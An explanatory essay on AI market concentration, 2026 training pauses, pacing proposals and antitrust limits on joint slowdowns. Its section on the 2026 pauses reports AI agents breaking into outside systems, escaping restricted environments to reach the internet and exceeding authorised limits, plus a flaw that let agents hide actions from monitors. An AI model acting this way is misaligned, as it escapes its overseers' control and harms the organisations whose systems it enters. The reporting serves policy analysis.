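Concentration gives one company's executives more control over the economy and over their regulators. Vipra and Korinek warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator that depends on a single company for technical knowledge may struggle to reject that company's claims about its own models. Customers also lose a way to discipline a careless supplier, because they can't easily leave if there is no other.

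A second danger is that many users rely on the same model. Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance of showing a serious fault in a given year, independently of the others.

| | One developer | Five developers with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model shows a fault | 2% | 9.6% |
| Chance that every user is affected at once | 2% | Almost zero |
| Average share of users affected | 2% | 2% |

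Having several developers is better than having one when a fault stops banks or hospitals from working, because most users can carry on and some can switch. But a single bad model is enough to let someone build a dangerous weapon, and five developers are nearly five times as likely as one to produce such a model. Having several developers also helps less if they all train on similar data with similar methods, because their models would then tend to share the same faults.

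Independent developers also give employees who criticize their company's safety practices another place to work. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. If OpenAI had been the only advanced developer, he would have had to choose between staying and giving up safety work on advanced AI. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI a few years before. Their departure gave the industry another source of safety research but also another strong competitor.

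Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new companies and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, price and access. These aims conflict, because a dominant company that can lose its position to a newcomer still has reason to hurry. They also warn that competition for control of the market could lead developers to release unsafe models quickly. Preventing such releases would therefore depend mainly on safety standards, however many companies led the market.

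Governments could also try to break up companies that have already merged, but this is difficult. The forum post *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* argues for a breakup partly on the grounds that DeepMind broke an agreement on the use of British patients' data. It suggests that Britain might use its law on investments that threaten national security, but acknowledges that the law covers deals only as far back as 2020, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Separating DeepMind could also add a competitor to the AI race, because Google would have reason to build a replacement.

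Having fewer developers would probably help most when the main danger is accidents in a close race, and do the most harm when the danger is misuse of power or a fault that all developers share. A merger would ease the race only if it involved the companies that set the pace. If two companies far behind the leader combined and caught up with it, the leader would have more reason to hurry.

### Why license-and-hire deals may give neither benefit

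When Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff in 2024, the industry lost an independent developer. Inflection had been too small to push OpenAI and Google to move faster, so the deal left the leading companies with about as much reason to hurry as before.

The deal may even have made the race closer. Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI's models until then, but it has since introduced its own. Inflection's former team probably contributed to them, though Microsoft might otherwise have hired other people to do the same work. A large cloud company that hires a startup's team can give it far more chips than the startup could have afforded. Such a deal may therefore increase the number of companies able to compete in building frontier models, even though it reduces the total number of companies.

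Such deals also reduce the variety of approaches and the number of places where a dissatisfied researcher can work. The startup's safety promises may not still apply after its staff move to the buyer, because those promises bind only the company that made them and the team now works under the buyer's rules. In a full purchase, the founders can make such promises a condition of the sale, as DeepMind's did. In a license-and-hire deal, they could ask for similar terms in their employment contracts, but those terms would end when the founders left.

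The hired team may work more safely at the larger company, which can afford more testing than a startup that is running out of money and has more to lose in court. Some startups would have closed anyway, so those deals did not remove a lasting competitor. But these advantages come from the buyer's resources, and a full purchase would provide them too.

Stricter merger review would not resolve concerns about AI safety. Britain's competition authority examined whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection would reduce competition in Britain, not whether it would make AI more dangerous. If authorities blocked more of these deals, more small developers might stay independent, but the largest companies would still be racing one another.

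## Whether competitors can slow down, alone or by agreement

The largest AI companies could ease the race by slowing down, whether by individual choice, by agreement, or because a law requires it. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed training or releases, although executives often say that no company can wait while its rivals carry on.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it delayed | What led to the delay | Outcome by early December |
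|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of its training for two weeks, announced 18 August; its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Ended |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of cyberattack abilities and riskier kinds of training, announced 31 August | Its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests | Training pause lasted several weeks |
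| Meta | A Muse model, disclosed 15 September | Concerns about safety and security | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from 20 September | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet | Resumed 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Shelved |
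| Anthropic | Training of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | A wish to improve security and the model's behaviour | Continuing |

Axios reported OpenAI's August pause, Reuters reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay. OpenAI also paused work on its Astra model after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. That pause can't have been long, because OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

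During its 11-day pause in frontier model training in September, OpenAI tested its defences by having AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and restarted training.

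Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's security. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

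Most of these delays followed an incident or a worrying test. A company whose agents are escaping has selfish reasons to stop, since the next break-in could damage its own systems or lead to legal action against it. Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence of whether a company will wait when nothing forces it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

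Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and so a weaker source. Outsiders can't check whether the next model would otherwise have been ready to train in November.

### What waiting cost

Competitors kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, eight days into OpenAI's pause. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that on 7 October Anthropic released the cheaper Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began rolling out a GPT-6 version of ChatGPT, and that Google announced an AI agent for office work the next day. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The companies had probably planned these launches long before, so the dates don't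 show that anyone took advantage of a rival's pause.

OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The extent of the harm is hard to judge because a company that stops training can keep selling its finished models, so any loss appears months later, when the next model is late.

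A model typically leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks. Eleven days is about a fifth of that time, and Anthropic's six weeks is most of it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Cloud contracts add to the cost of waiting. At full capacity, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone costs about $4.3 billion over six weeks, whether or not Anthropic is training a new model. During a delay, Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. A developer with fewer customers would have less use for them, so the same delay would hurt it more.

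Investors seem to have taken the news calmly. Anthropic's shares rose more than 8 percent, to about $99, on the day it disclosed the delay. Shares move for many reasons, but a delay that threatened the company's future would probably have lowered the price.

The claim that no competitor can wait is therefore too strong, at least for delays of a few weeks. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can wait for many months while the others continue. Anthropic was also in an unusually good position, having raised $81.3 billion eleven days before it disclosed the delay. Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower race.

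### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried about the Hugging Face break-in and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He proposed three steps:

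1. Developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators similar access to OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei. Altman suggested OpenAI might postpone its stock-market listing to focus on safety, International Business Times reports.

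On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and cited Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model, ETV Bharat reported. Separate decisions might be enough if every company were that careful, but Meta's caution does not protect anyone from a careless rival and may even give that rival a chance to get ahead.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's list of signatories did not include Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies.

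The companies went further on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and frontier development. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people.

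Google and Microsoft were less specific. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that "there is no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Neither statement commits Google or Microsoft to a slower pace. The article includes no statement from Amazon or Meta.

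The cloud companies have mixed interests in slowing AI development. A slowdown would reduce demand for training chips just after they have signed long leases for data centres. But customers would still pay to run existing models, and a serious accident could reduce demand at all of the companies.

### What an agreement would need

A developer that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so, and by Gan's calculation most of the danger remains. An agreement would need a rule that applies to every leading developer, a way to check that they obey it, and a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

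Amodei's rule would bar companies from using a new model to help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, except for safety work.

Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each generation of models and can't start work on the next until a waiting period ends. It would complete about 4.1 generations in two years with no wait, 3.8 with a 14-day wait and 2.7 with a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

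OpenAI would instead tie the rule to capability, requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A capability limit addresses the danger more directly than a waiting period, but it is easier to dispute. A model may score well on a text because it saw that text in training, and companies would have to agree on what to do when tests give conflicting results.

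Checking either rule requires access to unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could have that access, but thezvi thinks the companies are holding back some of what they promised to protect their intellectual property (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a reason not to upset it. Developers could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire the evaluators.

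The penalty must be higher when cheating is harder to detect:

penalty > gain from cheating ÷ probability of getting caught.

If a developer could gain $2 billion by skipping the wait and evaluators would catch it 40 percent of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. If they would catch it 80 percent of the time, just over $2.5 billion would be enough. Evaluators would also have to catch it early, because a developer might accept almost any fine for a decisive lead.

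The White House accord sets no common pace and no penalty. Amodei suggests a law that would go much further by letting the government block training runs and releases.

### The case against slowing down

Delay postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would lead to about 11,500 more deaths. But a six-week delay in training a model would not necessarily delay a treatment by six weeks, because clinical trials take up much of the development time. A serious accident could also set back useful AI by much more than six weeks.

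Foreign developers might not wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the rule would apply to each new generation. He therefore wants to combine a slower pace with stricter chip export controls, better protection of American models against theft, and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

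thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly in the ability to push the frontier forward without American models to follow. If that is right, a slower American frontier would slow Chinese developers too. The objection would be much stronger if Chinese companies took the lead.

Critics also suspect the leaders of protecting themselves from smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big developers can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. A $20 million audit would cost Anthropic 0.03 percent of its annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, but it would cost a startup with $100 million in sales 20 percent. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and change them.

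Sacks's objection is stronger against audits that every developer must pay for than against a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier. Such a waiting period would hold back the leaders first and give others time to catch up. A permanent limit on capability could be worse for newcomers, since they could never overtake the leaders by building a much better model.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. An independent court could review their decisions, but it would have to act within days or weeks to be useful to a company in a close race.

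Other critics think a slower pace is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new frontier models, Ya Libnan reports. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable.

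### When competition law forbids a joint delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without examining their actual effects or justifications. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

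Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a joint pause risks the harsher treatment because competitors would be agreeing to supply less. He applies the law to four schemes that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work after a model fails tests for dangerous abilities.

| Scheme | How it works | Legal risk |
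|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low if there is really no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when it reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None under antitrust law |

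Developers using a shared auditor could ask a court to apply the rule of reason by comparing themselves to a sports league. Courts accept that teams must agree on some rules, such as the size of the field, because the game couldn't exist without them. The comparison is imperfect, since AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything.

Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding was needed to prevent unsafe buildings. AI developers would have to show that their agreement helps competition, not only that it prevents accidents.

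OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a careful project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the project would presumably need the other company's consent, and Felstead thinks that this could turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

Most other safety cooperation is probably legal. Developers can test one another's models, report incidents to each other and develop common tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, share some safety information. The legal risk rises if developers also exchange planned prices or release dates.

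Four subscribers to AI services have sued over the September calls to slow down. On 18 September they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to develop AI more slowly, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. They rely heavily on the executives' public replies to Amodei. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

The subscribers may find it hard to prove an agreement. Courts have held that competitors who only watch and follow one another have not conspired, and Altman's most concrete promise was about evaluators, not output. The companies also launched new products in the following weeks, which makes it harder to show that customers lost anything.

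### Proposals to change the rules

One of Felstead's proposals for making cooperation legally safer for developers is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act guarantees that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the authorities limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

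He also supports an exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, based on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Congress would have to pass both changes. The competition authorities could act sooner by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. But guidelines would not stop private lawsuits like the one subscribers filed in September.

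American officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already allows legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse".

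These objections are persuasive about sharing test results and incident reports, but they don't settle whether companies may agree on a pace. Woodward alluded to a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity as a model, but it covers technical information about threats, not the timing of competitors' product releases. A developer can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance, but customers could still sue. Holland & Knight adds that directors must consider their duties to shareholders before joining a pacing agreement.

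Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that delay a model to obey the law are not conspiring. It could also apply the same rule to companies that would never sign an agreement, and punish any that broke it. According to Ya Libnan, Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Until it does, slowing down alone carries the least legal risk for a developer but leaves it most exposed to its competitors.
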